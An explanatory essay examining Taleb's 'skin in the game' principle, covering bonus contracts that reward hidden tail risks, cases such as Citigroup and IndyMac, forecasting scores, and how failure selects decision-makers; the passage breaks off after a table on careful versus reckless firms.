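# Skin in the game as a test of genuine and performed institutions

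## What does Taleb mean by skin in the game?

Decision-makers have skin in the game when they stand to lose if their decisions harm other people, as well as to gain if those decisions succeed. The phrase was already common in business and gambling, and in finance it often means only that a fund's managers have invested some of their own money in the fund. Nassim Nicholas Taleb, a trader for about two decades and later a professor at New York University, gave the phrase a wider and stricter sense. He argues that a bank, a profession or a government stays sound only if the people who make its decisions suffer from their own errors. Otherwise they have little reason to avoid harming others, and nothing removes them from their posts when they do. An institution run by such people may fail at its job for years while appearing to do it.

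In *Skin in the Game*, a short talk at Stanford University, Taleb (2013) stated the idea as a single rule, that nobody should put others at risk without risking harm to himself. Later that year, Taleb and the philosopher Constantine Sandis presented an academic version in *The Skin In The Game Heuristic for Protection Against Tail Events* (Taleb and Sandis, 2013). The paper is part probability theory and part ethics, and it appeared in the *Review of Behavioral Economics* in January 2014. In his best-selling book *Skin in the Game*, Taleb (2018) named asymmetry as the core concept behind the phrase.

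A bonus alone is not skin in the game, because it gives a manager a share of the gains but not of the losses. Suppose a manager can make a bet with a firm's money that either gains $10 million or loses $30 million, with equal chances. On average the firm loses $10 million. A manager who receives a tenth of any gain and pays nothing after a loss can expect to make $500,000 from the same bet. If the manager must also pay a tenth of any loss, he or she can expect to lose $1 million, and so declines the bet. Taleb and Sandis call this penalty a "reverse bonus", and say that bankers and corporate managers almost never face one. By their figures, the US stock market cost investors up to $2 trillion between 2000 and 2010 compared with holding cash or Treasury bills, while managers collected more than $400 billion in pay. The comparison is crude, since much of that pay was for ordinary work, but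 it shows that the contracts favored managers over investors.

### The builder and the banker

Taleb's oldest example is the code of the Babylonian king Hammurabi, which is about 3,800 years old. In the translation in Fordham University's *Ancient History Sourcebook*, the code sets a builder's fee at two shekels for each sar of surface and lists the penalties for bad work. If the house falls and kills its owner, the builder is put to death. If it kills the owner's slave, the builder gives the owner a slave. If it ruins goods, he replaces them and rebuilds the house at his own expense.

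Taleb and Sandis call this law the best risk-management rule ever, for reasons that have more to do with knowledge than revenge. A builder knows more about the house than the buyer or the inspector, and can save money where nobody will look, especially in the foundation. Hiding a weakness is easier than finding one, so it makes sense for the builder to bear the danger. In his talk at Google, *Skin in the Game*, Taleb (2019) interpreted the law to mean that nobody may walk away from risks they have created for others.

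The code itself is a little narrower than that, because its rule covers a builder who "does not construct it properly". According to the essay printed with the translation, Babylonian law did not ordinarily hold people responsible for accidents or ask for more than proper care. If the house killed the owner's son, the builder's son died, which put the penalty on someone who had decided nothing. The essay's author also had no evidence of how these sentences were carried out. The code is good evidence of what one ancient lawgiver thought was just, but it doesn't show that Babylonian houses were sound.

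Taleb's modern example is what he calls the Bob Rubin trade. Robert Rubin, a former US Treasury secretary, collected more than $120 million from Citibank in the decade before the crash of 2008, according to the prologue of *Skin in the Game* (Penguin, 2019). Fortune (2016) gives the sum as $126 million over nearly ten years. When taxpayers rescued the bank, he returned none of it and pleaded uncertainty. Someone making this kind of trade earns steady money from a risk that seldom causes losses, keeps the money when it does, and calls the loss unforeseeable. Rubin chaired the executive committee of the board and reportedly approved of the bank taking more risk in the mid-2000s. By late summer 2007, it had $55 billion of direct exposure to subprime bonds, which are backed by home loans to borrowers with weak credit. Rubin later told the commission investigating the crisis that he regretted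 the failure to see it coming, which he said almost everyone in finance had shared, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Two former Citigroup executives apologize for crisis and bailout*.

Fortune (2008) reported that Rubin was paid $17.3 million for 2006 and received no bonus for 2007, a year so bad that nobody earned one under the bank's executive plan. He did lose something, then, but he didn't have to return any pay from earlier years. *U.S. turns a $12-billion profit on Citigroup bailout* (Los Angeles Times, 2010) reports that the government came out of the rescue ahead, so Taleb's claim that assistant schoolteachers and factory supervisors were paying for Rubin's losses needs more correction. By the Treasury's own account, taxpayers carried the risk of a far worse result. They had not agreed to carry that risk, and Rubin's pay in the good years did not depend on whether they would have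 to.

### What economists had already said

Economists call this general difficulty an agency problem. It arises when one party, the principal, relies on another, the agent, whose interests differ and whose conduct the principal cannot fully observe. Shareholders rely on managers in this way, and patients rely on surgeons. Moral hazard is the tendency to take more risk when someone else bears part of the loss. A household with full insurance against theft, for example, has less reason to lock the door. Citigroup had both problems, since its managers were risking other people's money and its lenders could hope for a rescue. In the U.S. Senate's *Senate Hearing 111-472*, a congressional oversight panel said it had reached the "inescapable conclusion" that the bank had an implicit government guarantee.

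Taleb and Sandis grant that economists have studied agency and moral hazard at length since at least 1973, but they object to what that work left out, beginning with opacity. In the usual model, the agent knows something the principal does not, but in an opaque system neither can judge the danger from the record, because ten good years are almost no evidence about a loss that comes once in fifty years. The agent still has one advantage, which is enough to cause harm: "the agent knows which tail events do not affect him."

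The second gap they find concerns rare, very large losses, where opacity matters most. In these domains, which statisticians call fat-tailed, a single extreme observation can be comparable in size to the sum of all observations. The true average then depends on events that few people have seen, and a small error in a model can make an event with a one-in-fifty chance look like one in a million. Someone who shares only in the gains can profit by replacing small, visible losses with an enormous hidden one, even when this makes the principal poorer.

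They add that economists treat a penalty as a way to change behaviour and forget that it also removes people. A bad driver shares the dangers of the road and sooner or later stops driving, but a bad forecaster who loses nothing when a forecast is wrong goes on forecasting. In the book Taleb calls skin in the game "more filter than deterrence". His emphasis makes sense because no threat will deter a person who sincerely believes the risk is small.

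Only a limited version of the charge of neglect is fair. Taleb and Sandis acknowledge that Bengt Holmström came close to the issue of opacity in 1979, and economists have their own term, the "peso problem", for rare large events that distort a record. Their better claim is that standard theory did not combine agency, opacity and fat tails and treat the combination as the main case.

### How strong the claim is

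Taleb and Sandis call their rule necessary but perhaps not sufficient. They cite a finding that counts against sufficiency. Ulrike Malmendier and Geoffrey Tate found overconfident chief executives who put too much of their own wealth into their companies, and Taleb and Sandis think they took more risk because of it. Taleb and Sandis are less consistent about necessity. In the abstract, they say that anyone whose action might harm others must face some damage, "regardless of context". In the body, they argue that nothing can replace skin in the game where opacity comes on top of the agent's private knowledge. This narrower claim leaves open that an inspector might be enough for a plain, visible hazard, such as a missing handrail.

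They are generous about what counts as exposure. Money can stand in for harm in kind, and here they borrow a Talmudic argument against reading "eye for eye" literally: a blind man who put out someone's eye would otherwise go free. Nor must people always use what they make. A cook should taste the food and a helicopter mechanic should be ready to fly in the machine, but a barber cannot cut his own hair, and the maker of a cancer drug need not take it unless he falls ill. (Taleb told the Stanford audience that somebody in Brazil had cut helicopter crashes by making engineers take random monthly flights. The story came from a reader, and Taleb gave no figures.)

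Reputation counts too, so a surgeon whose visible mistakes reduce later earnings has skin in the game. They say reputation fails as a check when the gains far exceed it, or when the harm comes late and others can be blamed. By this standard Rubin had some skin in the game, and the complaint against the trade has to be that it was very little compared with $126 million. That complaint is reasonable, but it makes the general claim harder to test, because nearly everyone has a reputation to lose, and after any failure a defender of the rule can reply that too little was at stake.

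Taleb and Sandis also present the rule as a rule of thumb between willing people, which needs no state to enforce it. A customer can agree to buy a seller's goods if the seller uses them too, and a listener can ignore any forecaster who has no money on the forecast. This helps people who can refuse to deal, but not the taxpayers behind Citigroup, who had no contract with the bank to refuse. Several of Taleb's favourite cases are in fact laws or proposals for laws. They include Hammurabi's code and Ralph Nader's proposal, which Taleb and Sandis endorse, that those who vote for a war should face the draft themselves or see their kin face it. In the book, Taleb also credits tort law, the right to sue for harm, with restoring some of the seller's exposure. Where nobody can impose exposure, Taleb and Sandis would shrink the system so that errors do less damage. The economist Kling, in a sympathetic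 review, *Playing the Game of Life to Avoid Losing*, reads the book as a strong case for liberty and against central authority. Taleb and Sandis are more guarded in the paper, where they say they object to centralised welfare rather than to welfare itself.

### The moral side

The rule for managing risk rests on an old moral rule. The Golden Rule tells people to treat others as they would like to be treated. Taleb prefers the negative version, the Silver Rule, which tells people not to do to others what they would not want done to themselves. The Golden Rule can be intrusive. For example, Taleb likes raw Lebanese meat, but he does not think other people should have to eat it. People also know more clearly what is bad for them than what is good.

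Taleb and Sandis classify conduct by who bears the losses from a risk. People with no skin in the game keep the benefits and pass the losses to someone else, which Taleb and Sandis consider selfish. People with their own skin in the game bear their own losses. This is ordinary decency, neither selfish nor selfless, and it describes most of what most people do. A few people put their skin in someone else's game, taking losses so that others benefit, and Taleb and Sandis call them heroes and saints. The rule forbids only the first kind of conduct and doesn't require the third.

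Taleb and Sandis hold that imposing the risk is wrong, whatever happens next. They judge two equally reckless drivers alike, even if one kills a pedestrian and the other gets home safely. By the same reasoning, the $12 billion profit the Treasury happened to make on the rescue does not excuse those who made the rescue necessary.

### How much exposure is enough?

The book says that whoever takes the rewards must take "some of the risks", and pay "some price" for harm. In *Dead Weight*, a hostile 2019 review in Skeptic, Chris Edwards asked what "some" means. He asked whether a football coach who endangers young men's brains must take blows to the head or whether losing the game is enough, and whether surgeons should stand ready to suffer whatever their patients suffer. Edwards observed that everyone can recognise asymmetry, but that Taleb never says what symmetry looks like. The Economist's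 *Nassim Taleb explains the power of "skin in the game"* (2018) made a similar point about Taleb himself, who condemns the intervention in Libya from a safe distance, though the people of Benghazi might have been slaughtered without it. Taleb defends himself by saying that he names the people he attacks so that they can sue him, but the risk of a lawsuit, though real, is hardly of the same order as the risk those people faced.

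In the earlier paper, Taleb and Sandis wrote that a person who provides a service need not face the same harm as the client, only risks "costly enough to be a disincentive". Hammurabi's code did not require equal harm from surgeons either. A surgeon whose operation killed a free man lost his hands, not his life, and one who killed a freed man's slave had to replace the slave. A modern surgeon who can lose a licence, a reputation and a damages claim meets Taleb and Sandis's standard.

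This answer gives up strict symmetry, though, and the penalty it requires instead can be very high. Suppose a builder saves $10,000 with a shallow foundation that adds one chance in a thousand of collapse. To deter a builder who thinks only of money, the penalty must exceed $10 million, and the rarer the collapse, the larger it must be. Yet in the Stanford talk Taleb said that the losses could be small so long as there was some disincentive. That cannot be right for the rare disasters that concern him most. A penalty large enough to deter may also be too small to remove anyone, and removal is the effect he values more. A footnote in the 2013 paper sets a much higher standard, at least for money managers, who have enough skin in the game only if they are so heavily invested that a blow-up can leave them worse off on balance. Rubin would have met that standard only if he had stood to lose more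 than the $126 million.

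## How can a decision-maker profit by hiding rare losses?

An ordinary bonus contract rewards the Bob Rubin trade, so making it takes no special cunning. Taleb and Sandis show why with a short probability argument. An agent manages a client's money and takes a fixed share of every gain. The agent pays nothing towards losses, but the client ends the contract after the first one.

### The expected-pay formula

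Let F be the chance of a gain in any one period, E the average size of a gain, and g the agent's share. Suppose also that one period's result has no effect on the next. The agent earns something in the first period if it brings a gain, which has chance F. Earning something in the second period takes two gains in a row, with chance F², and in the third period three in a row, with chance F³. The sum of these chances is the number of periods in which the agent can expect to earn something:

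F + F² + F³ + … = F/(1 − F)

Each of those periods is worth g × E on average, so over the whole contract

expected pay = g × E × F/(1 − F)

This formula is exact if the contract has no end date, and approximately correct if the contract can run much longer than a typical string of gains. It does not include the size of the loss, and only larger or more frequent gains raise the agent's pay.

Suppose the agent takes 20% of gains and can choose between two strategies.

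| | Strategy A | Strategy B |
|---|---|---|
| Gain | 10, with chance 0.6 | 6, with chance 0.95 |
| Loss | 5, with chance 0.4 | 200, with chance 0.05 |
| Average result per period | +4 | −4.3 |
| Expected gains before the first loss | 1.5 | 19 |
| Agent's expected pay, sharing gains only | 3 | 22.8 |
| Agent's expected pay, sharing gains and losses | 2 | −17.2 |

The agent earns more than seven times as much from B, the strategy that ruins the client. Before fees, a client whose agent chooses B can expect gains of 114 and then a loss of 200. If the loss were 2,000, the agent's expected pay would still be 22.8.

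Much of B's appeal comes from the threat of dismissal. If the client never dismissed anyone, the agent would earn 1.2 per period from A and 1.14 from B, and so would slightly prefer A. A client who dismisses agents for even small losses teaches them to avoid those losses whatever the consequences. Taleb (2010), in *Why Did The Crisis of 2008 Happen?*, described the same incentive in banks, where bonuses come every year and disasters every few years. A manager paid this way does best by putting off the loss as long as possible. The effect is weaker where a dismissed agent can easily find an equally good job.

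### Why the client cannot see it

Strategy B gets through ten periods without a loss about 60% of the time. Strategy A does so less than 1% of the time, and loses in four periods out of ten on average. A client comparing a clean record from B with a typical record from A would see steady gains of 6 from B and uneven results averaging 4 from A, and would probably choose B.

Waiting longer helps little. A client might start out thinking that an agent is equally likely to be using B or a strategy that never loses. After ten periods without a loss, the client should still put the chance of B at about 37%. Taleb (2008) suggests in *The Fourth Quadrant* that estimating how often an event occurs takes a record about three times as long as the typical gap between events. For B that means 60 periods, and if the periods are years, few clients or agents will last that long.

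B is negatively skewed, meaning that its extreme results are nearly all losses. In such a distribution, most results usually lie above the true average, as 95% of them do with B. Taleb and Sandis give examples from standard families of distributions. In a lognormal distribution reversed so that its long tail is on the loss side, 69% of results are better than the average if the spread is moderate, and 84% if it is wide. In a similarly reversed Pareto distribution, with the tail that produces the "80/20" rule, the share is just over 90%. An observer who mistakes the typical result for the average will therefore overrate the strategy.

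Comparing many agents makes the error worse, because those who suffered the large loss have dropped out. Taleb (2008), in *Errors, Robustness, and The Fourth Quadrant*, notes that survivors' records overstate the average and understate the risk. If 100 funds followed strategy B for ten periods, about 60 would remain, all with perfect records.

The economist Andrew Lo invented a fund, Capital Decimation Partners, to show how good such a record can look. *Risk Management for Hedge Funds* (Lo, 2001) argues that the usual measures of risk miss many of the dangers in hedge funds. The imaginary fund sold put options, which insure their buyers against a fall in share prices. According to Review of Economics' *Econbrowser on Hedge Fund Risk* (2011), it would have turned $100 million into $2.7 billion between 1992 and 1999, without a losing year. The same sum in an index of large American companies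 would have grown to $367 million. The fund used its capital to guarantee payment to the buyers and put the proceeds from selling the options into larger bets. The economist James Hamilton explained on Econbrowser that a large enough fall in the market would eventually wipe it out.

### Would a share of the loss cure it?

In the example, an agent who bears 20% of every gain and every loss would prefer A, because whatever is bad for the client is also bad for the agent. Bearing a little over 10% of losses would be enough. This assumes the agent has enough money to pay.

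Taking back earlier bonuses after a loss can make the dangerous strategy even more attractive by comparison. Suppose the contract lasts ten periods and the agent must return every bonus if a loss occurs. An agent using B has about a 60% chance of keeping bonuses totaling 12, for an expected 7.2. An agent using A has almost no chance of ten gains in a row and can expect only 0.12. B gains this advantage because the agent forfeits the same bonuses for a loss of 5 as for a loss of 200.

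In *The Hedge Fund Game* (2008), Dean Foster and Peyton Young showed that unskilled managers can exploit any fee contract that has no penalty for poor results, earning at least as much per dollar of expected return as the most skilled managers. In *Gaming performance fees by portfolio managers*, they proved that no pay scheme can separate skilled managers from unskilled ones based on past returns alone. An earlier version of that paper found that unskilled managers could still capture a sizable part of the fees under postponed pay, clawbacks or outright penalties. This work supports Taleb and Sandis on the danger of contracts without penalties, but it also suggests that penalties are not enough unless the client knows what the manager holds and how the manager trades.

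Makarov and Plantin (2015), in *Rewarding Trading Skills without Inducing Gambling*, are more optimistic about contracts. In their model, even managers who could trade well may choose losing trades with a hidden tail risk, because these trades make them look more skilled for a while. A long-term contract can discourage this by adjusting when the manager is paid, based on results so far.

### When money follows success

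So far the agent has managed the same sum in every period. In practice a run of gains attracts money, so Taleb and Sandis let the sum under management grow at a constant rate until the first loss, and calculate a multiplier that replaces F/(1 − F). The first four columns of figures below are theirs. The last column recalculates the F = 0.9 case by adding up the agent's pay as it is earned.

| Growth rate per period | F = 0.6 | F = 0.7 | F = 0.8 | F = 0.9 | F = 0.9, recalculated |
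|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.5 | 2.32 | 3.72 | 5.47 | 7.9 |
| 0.1 | 2.57 | 4.8 | 10.07 | 19.59 | 18.9 |
| 0.2 | 4.93 | 12.05 | 34.55 | 86.53 | 62.4 |
| 0.3 | 11.09 | 38.15 | 147.57 | 445.59 | 272 |

The simple formula gives 9 for F = 0.9 without growth, but the published figure is 5.47. Part of the gap arises because the published figures match a contract of at most 20 periods, which lowers the true value to 7.9. The rest arises because Taleb and Sandis count the cases where a loss follows zero gains, one gain, two gains, and so on, but omit the case where the agent gets through all 20 periods without a loss. That outcome has a 12% probability and is the most profitable.

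When the sum under management grows, a second error works in the opposite direction and soon outweighs the first. The published calculation computes the agent's pay for all earlier gains as if the sum had always been as large as it was when the loss came. With a growth rate of 0.3 (about 35% per period) and a loss in the tenth period, the nine earlier gains count for 181 in the published method, but for only 54 if each is weighted by the sum managed at the time.

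The correction changes the size of the effect but not its direction. At F = 0.9, growth of 0.3 makes the agent's expected pay about 34 times as large, not the 81 times implied by the published table. At F = 0.6, growth raises the recalculated multiplier only from 1.5 to 4.2, because an agent who often has small losses seldom keeps the job long enough to benefit. Growth therefore increases the reward for hiding losses. It also increases the damage, because the loss falls on the largest sum the agent has managed.

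Taleb and Sandis illustrate this with IndyMac, a Californian mortgage lender that failed in July 2008. According to the Treasury Office of Inspector General's *Material Loss Review of IndyMac Bank, FSB* (2009), its assets grew from nearly $5 billion in 2000 to over $30 billion in early 2008. That is roughly 26% a year, between the two highest growth rates in the table. Its yearly lending rose from about $10 billion to $90 billion by 2006. IndyMac made loans, often without checking what borrowers earned, and sold them to investors. In 2006 its profit was 3% on adjustable-rate loans, compared with 0.9% on the standard loans it sold to government-sponsored buyers.

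IndyMac's senior managers began to see as early as 2004 that property values were likely to fall, but the money set aside for bad loans shrank as a share of total loans until 2007, when losses began to appear. The lender's supervisor, the Office of Thrift Supervision, took growth and profit as evidence of capable management. Apart from a brief downgrade in 2001, it kept IndyMac at the second-best of five ratings until 2008. Investors stopped buying IndyMac's loans in late 2007, leaving it with $10.7 billion of them. At the end of 2008, officials estimated that its failure would cost the federal deposit insurance fund $10.7 billion also.

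The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, which runs that fund, sued the former chief executive, Michael Perry, for negligence. It blamed him for more than $600 million of losses on loans that IndyMac could not sell, according to the Los Angeles Times' *FDIC sues IndyMac ex-CEO Michael Perry* (2011). Perry settled for $1 million of his own money and a ban from banking, and the agency could also seek up to $11 million from his insurers, according to Fox Business' *IndyMac CEO settles FDIC financial crisis case*. The insurers had not agreed to pay, The D&O Diary's *IndyMac CEO Settles FDIC's Failed Bank Suit* (2012) reported. By then the estimated cost of the failure had reached $12.8 billion. Perry's payment was less than 0.01% of that, not counting any fall in the value of his shares.

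IndyMac illustrates how exposure can grow while losses stay out of sight, but it is a poor example of deliberate concealment. In early 2007 Perry warned his executives about the riskier loans and wanted to make them more conservative. The formula does not depend on bad intentions, since an agent who sincerely thinks strategy B is safe receives the same pay. The danger was also visible to anyone who looked beyond the profits. The inspectors opened 22 files on overdue loans and found little sign that anyone had checked the borrowers. One file, for a $1.5 million loan, contained valuations of the property from $639,000 upwards and no explanation for using the highest. This fits Foster and Young's point that a client needs to see the holdings as well as the returns.

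### Forecasters

Forecasters can profit in a similar way without managing money. A forecaster whose reputation depends on how often they are right does best to predict likely events of little importance and ignore unlikely ones that would matter a great deal. Taleb and Sandis observe that people with their own money at risk can be wrong more often than right and still make money, so long as they win enough when they are right.

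Taleb (2019), in *On the Statistical Differences between Binary Forecasts and Real World Payoffs*, illustrates the difference between accuracy and payoff with a trader who tells his manager that the market will probably rise. The manager is furious to discover that the trader has bet on a fall, but the forecast and the bet are consistent. If the market has a 90% chance of rising by 1 and a 10% chance of falling by 20, a forecaster who always says "up" will be right nine times in ten, but a trader who always bets on a fall will make 1.1 per bet on average.

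A decision-maker can also estimate the chance of a disaster correctly and still misjudge the losses, because the size of a disaster may vary enormously. Taleb compares the average loss beyond a high threshold with the threshold itself. For quantities that follow a bell curve, the two become almost equal as the threshold rises. For a Pareto distribution with the "80/20" tail, the average loss is nearly eight times the threshold. In *Errors, Robustness, and The Fourth Quadrant*, Taleb gives the example of Morgan Stanley, an investment bank that predicted a credit crisis but still needed rescuing because it had not foreseen how severe the crisis would be.

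Taleb and Sandis want forecasters to disclose their investments instead of their opinions. An investment shows which way someone expects things to go and how much they stand to gain or lose. This works for share prices, but few people hold an investment that would show how likely they think a war is.

Philip Tetlock, a psychologist whose research team won a series of forecasting tournaments sponsored by the US intelligence services, has defended a different approach, in which the sponsors rather than the competitors chose the questions. This made it harder to build a record on easy ones. Taleb and others later called this work a "masquerade" that claimed to measure the risk of extreme events. Tetlock, Lu and Mellers (2022), in *False Dichotomy Alert*, reply that it was never meant to measure that risk. The tournaments used questions that could be settled soon, about events that experts thought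 had a 10% to 90% chance of happening. For rare disasters, the three researchers suggest other methods, such as asking forecasters about a full range of outcomes and using a logarithmic score.

The penalty for underestimating a rare disaster depends heavily on the choice of score. Suppose one forecaster gives a disaster a chance of one in a thousand, another gives it one in a million, and it happens. The Brier score, which the tournaments used, is based on the square of the error, so it rates the two almost equally badly. The logarithmic score makes the second forecaster's penalty twice as large. However, neither score penalizes either forecaster until a disaster happens, and a disaster with a yearly chance of one in a thousand has a 97% chance of not happening during a thirty-year career.

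Tetlock and colleagues concede that their methods probably help less as events become rarer, but they argue convincingly that nobody can do without estimates of how likely rare events are. Governments cannot prepare for every imaginable catastrophe, and to choose among them they need some judgment of how likely each one is. Tetlock and colleagues ask what a prudent American president would have done in the autumn of 2019 if intelligence briefings had raised the estimated chance of a pandemic in 2020 from 1% to 10%. They also ask whether a proven record of accurate forecasts would have made him more likely to act on the briefings.

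## How does exposure to failure select who stays in charge?

Taleb values filtering above deterrence. Filtering removes people who make bad decisions, so it can improve a system even if nobody in it changes, whereas better forecasts and heavier penalties aim to change what decision-makers do. Many bad pilots, he writes, are at the bottom of the Atlantic, and many bad drivers are in the local cemetery. The remaining pilots and drivers are safer on average than the original group, even if they fly and drive exactly as they did before.

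Suppose that 90 of a country's 100 private pilots each have a one-in-a-thousand chance of a fatal crash in any year, and the other ten each have a one-in-ten chance. The average risk is about 1.1% a year. If nobody new takes up flying, ten years of crashes will probably kill six or seven of the bad pilots and one of the good ones. The average risk among the survivors will then be a little under 0.5% a year, even though no individual pilot has improved.

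Taleb thinks that transport became safer largely because bad drivers and pilots died in their own crashes. He gives no figures, and on the roads this process must be slow. Even if a bad driver had a one-in-a-thousand chance of dying at the wheel each year, 96% of bad drivers would survive forty years of driving. Taking away their licences would get them off the road sooner. Airlines have also learned from pilots who lived to report their mistakes.

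### Crooks and fools

In a footnote, Taleb and Sandis divide the people who build up hidden risks into crooks, who know a strategy is dangerous but use it because someone else will bear the losses, and fools, who believe it is safe. They expect skin in the game to deal with crooks in the short term, through incentives, and with fools only in the long term, by forcing them out.

Strategy B from the earlier example, which has a 5% chance of a loss of 200 in each period, shows how long that can take. If they must bear a fifth of the loss, a crook will switch to the safer strategy at once, but a fool will carry on because he doesn't expect a loss. The loss comes after 20 periods on average, and 36% of fools will still be in business after 20 periods. If the chance of loss were 1%, 82% would still be in business after the same time.

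Carlos, a bond trader in Taleb's book *Fooled by Randomness*, was a fool in this sense. According to The 7 Circles' *Fooled By Randomness 3*, he made $80 million over several years from emerging-market bonds, buying more whenever prices dipped. In 1998 prices kept falling, and he lost $300 million in one summer. Carlos had skin in the game, because he had put much of his own money into the same Russian bonds as his fund. This didn't deter him, and it removed him only after he had lost nearly four times what he had made. Jorion (2001), reviewing the book, observed that the traders in such stories had all in effect sold options, as Lo's imaginary fund did.

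Taleb concluded that the most successful traders at any moment are likely to be those who best fit the latest market cycle. Derek Sivers, in his notes on Taleb's book, records that Taleb thought Darwinian fitness applies only over a very long time. Over a shorter period, the people at the top may be those who have not yet had their loss. *Hedge Fund Returns* (Kurdas, 2004) reports that Taleb went further at a 2004 seminar, where he argued that success in managing money is mainly due to chance. In his later book, he praises hedge funds because their owners have at least half their wealth in them and "go down with the ship". These views are compatible only if losing their own money removes some bad managers but doesn't show that the remaining ones are good.

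### Selection among firms

Economists used the idea of selection long before Taleb. Alchian (1950), in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, objected to the usual assumption that firms maximize profits. He argued that under uncertainty each choice has a range of possible results, and nobody can know beforehand which choice will be most profitable. He proposed to start from results instead. Firms that make a profit survive and those that make losses disappear, whatever their owners intended.

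Alchian imagined thousands of travellers leaving Chicago on roads they have picked at random. Only one road has petrol stations, so before long only the travellers on that road are still moving. They were lucky, though an observer might call them far-sighted. If someone moves the petrol to another road, the travellers stranded there will start moving again, and the pattern of traffic will change even though no one has switched roads.

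Taleb's point about pilots can also apply to a whole economy. Suppose wages rise and every businessman truthfully says he has not changed his workforce. Firms that happen to use less labour now have lower costs than their competitors and are more likely to survive, so the average firm ends up using less labour.

Alchian was more cautious than Taleb about the quality of survivors. A firm has to beat only its actual competitors, just as a race has a winner even if all the runners loaf. He also thought that greater uncertainty made profits more likely to go to "venturesome and lucky" people than to careful ones. This is awkward for Taleb, who is mainly concerned with the areas where uncertainty is greatest.

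Alchian borrowed an example from the French mathematician Émile Borel to show that a firm can survive for a long time by luck. Two million Parisians pair off and toss coins, once a second for eight hours a day. Each pair stops as soon as both players have won the same number of tosses. Alchian reports that about a hundred pairs would still be playing after ten years, and a dozen or so after a thousand if the players left the game to their heirs. (The standard formula gives slightly fewer, about 80 and 8.) A firm may therefore have lasted a century entirely by chance, and nobody can tell without knowing how many firms started and what risks they took.

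In 1953, Milton Friedman used the selection argument to defend the assumption that Alchian had attacked. He argued that firms behave as if they maximized profits because those that behave otherwise tend to lose resources. According to Econlib's *Golden Parachutes the Alchian Thesis*, economists have since interpreted Alchian's argument through Friedman's, although Alchian required only that profits be positive.

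Dutta and Radner's *Profit Maximization and the Market Selection Hypothesis* (1999) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion to Friedman's. In their model, a firm's owner decides how much of its earnings to keep as a reserve and how much to pay out. Each extra dollar in the reserve earns less than the one before, so an owner who wants the most valuable stream of payouts stops adding to the reserve at some fixed level. A long enough run of losses will exhaust a reserve of that size, and given unlimited time, such a run is almost certain to occur. A firm that always pays out less than its average earnings has some chance of never failing. If new firms are varied enough, practically all surviving firms after a very long time will be ones that did not maximize profits.

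This result supports Taleb's view that survival and profit are different goals, and that exposure to failure eventually favours people who put survival first. But it concerns an unlimited future, and over a banker's career the owners with thin reserves and large payments may look like the better managers.

### The Lindy effect

If failure removes the weak, age should be a sign of strength. Taleb calls this the Lindy effect, after a New York deli where actors supposedly noticed that a Broadway show that had run for 100 days could be expected to run for 100 more. He applies it to anything without a natural limit on its life, including books, ideas and institutions. In his essay *An Expert Named Lindy* (2020), he argues that the effect depends on skin in the game. Things with no contact with reality "may survive for no reason for a while", and then collapse and harm others.

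Ord (2023), in *The Lindy Effect*, showed that the pattern doesn't require anything to grow stronger. The surviving pilots in the earlier example were safer as a group after ten years because the worst had gone, which Ord calls winnowing. A single object can also show the effect if nobody knows how fragile it is. Suppose an urn holds an unknown proportion of black balls, with every proportion equally likely, and someone repeatedly draws a ball and puts it back. The urn's contents never change, but each white ball is evidence that few of the balls are black, so the observer's estimate of the chance that the next is black falls to 1 in 12 after ten white balls in a row and to 1 in 102 after a hundred.

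The Lindy effect can appear even if each object becomes more likely to fail every year, provided the increase is not too fast and observers are uncertain enough about how robust the object was initially. Taleb partly anticipated this when he wrote that the technologies prone to ageing are already dead. In 2021 he proposed another explanation, in which an object's health rises and falls at random and its life ends when health reaches a lower limit. Borel's coin game follows the same rule and therefore shows a very strong Lindy effect, even though neither player has any skill. A pair who have been playing for ten years have an even chance of playing for at least thirty more.

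Winnowing still helps someone who has to choose. An old bridge is probably safer than an untested one, even if it has never become stronger, but its age is evidence only about the dangers it has withstood.

Listed companies do not show the effect clearly. *The mortality of companies* (Daepp, Hamilton and colleagues, 2015) examined more than 25,000 North American firms between 1950 and 2009. About half of any group of firms disappeared within a decade, and older firms were about as likely to disappear as younger ones. If the stock market had steadily weeded out weak firms, the older ones should have been safer. However, mergers and acquisitions accounted for 45% of the exits, and bankruptcies and liquidations together for only 8%, so most of these companies did not fail in Taleb's sense. Even so, lifespans followed roughly the same pattern whatever the cause of exit.

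Taleb's use of the effect to judge ideas is weaker. In *Opacity*, an online notebook, he predicts that findings in psychology will not hold up unless they have an antecedent in the classics. He traces cognitive dissonance to Aesop, for example, and loss aversion to Seneca. But he doesn't count the ancient maxims that turned out to be wrong, and without that count nobody can say how much a classical antecedent improves an idea's chances. Mistaken practices can also last, as bloodletting did for about two thousand years. Taleb could reply that doctors lost nothing when their patients died, but then an idea's age is a good sign only if we already know who bore the losses.

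### What selection needs

For failure to improve the people in charge, several conditions have to hold:

- Decision-makers differ in ways that affect their chance of failing.
- There are many of them, with many occasions to fail, so that luck averages out.
- Failure removes the person or firm responsible.
- Failures are largely independent, so that some firms fail while others carry on.
- The traits that helped the survivors persist, both in the survivors and in those who copy or replace them, and continue to be useful.

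Restaurants, an example on the website Fourmilab, come close to meeting all of these conditions. There are thousands of them, they vary widely, and an owner who cannot attract customers loses the business. When one closes, the restaurant next door usually stays open. Restaurants open and close all the time, yet most cities always have a wide choice of places to eat.

Exposure to failure is much less effective at selecting who stays in charge of banks. Banks hold similar assets, so they tend to fail together. Taleb and Sandis say that banks lost around $4.7 trillion in 2008 before government bailouts, and that such episodes wipe out all the profits of the good years. A government can let one bank fail but can hardly let them all fail, so it rescues them and protects the people whom failure should have removed. Even when a bank closes, the managers who took the risk may have left years earlier.

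It is also harder to tell good firms from bad ones when the bad ones would all fail together. If each of a thousand reckless firms has its own 1% chance of ruin every year, about ten will fail in the first year and others can take note. If they would instead all be ruined by a single shock, which also has a 1% chance of happening each year, there is an 82% chance that none of them will fail for twenty years.

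Other firms may copy the ones with hidden risks before the loss arrives. Alchian treated imitation as the economic counterpart of heredity, because firms adopt whatever the successful ones seem to have in common. That may include the hidden risk, since Taleb and Sandis observe that companies with hidden risks tend to outperform others in small samples.

### When the reckless win

Even if every condition holds, selection can favour the wrong firms. Suppose 1,000 careful firms and 1,000 reckless ones start with the same capital. The careful firms grow by 5% a year and the reckless ones by 10%, and any firm that fails loses everything. In both cases below, the reckless firms are ten times as likely to fail as the careful ones.

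| After 20 years | Ruin is common | Ruin is rare |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly chance of ruin, careful firms | 1% | 0.1% |
| Yearly chance of ruin, reckless firms | 10% | 1% |
| Careful firms surviving | 818 | 980 |
| Reckless firms surviving | 122 | 818 |
| Reckless firms' share of surviving capital | 27% | 68% |

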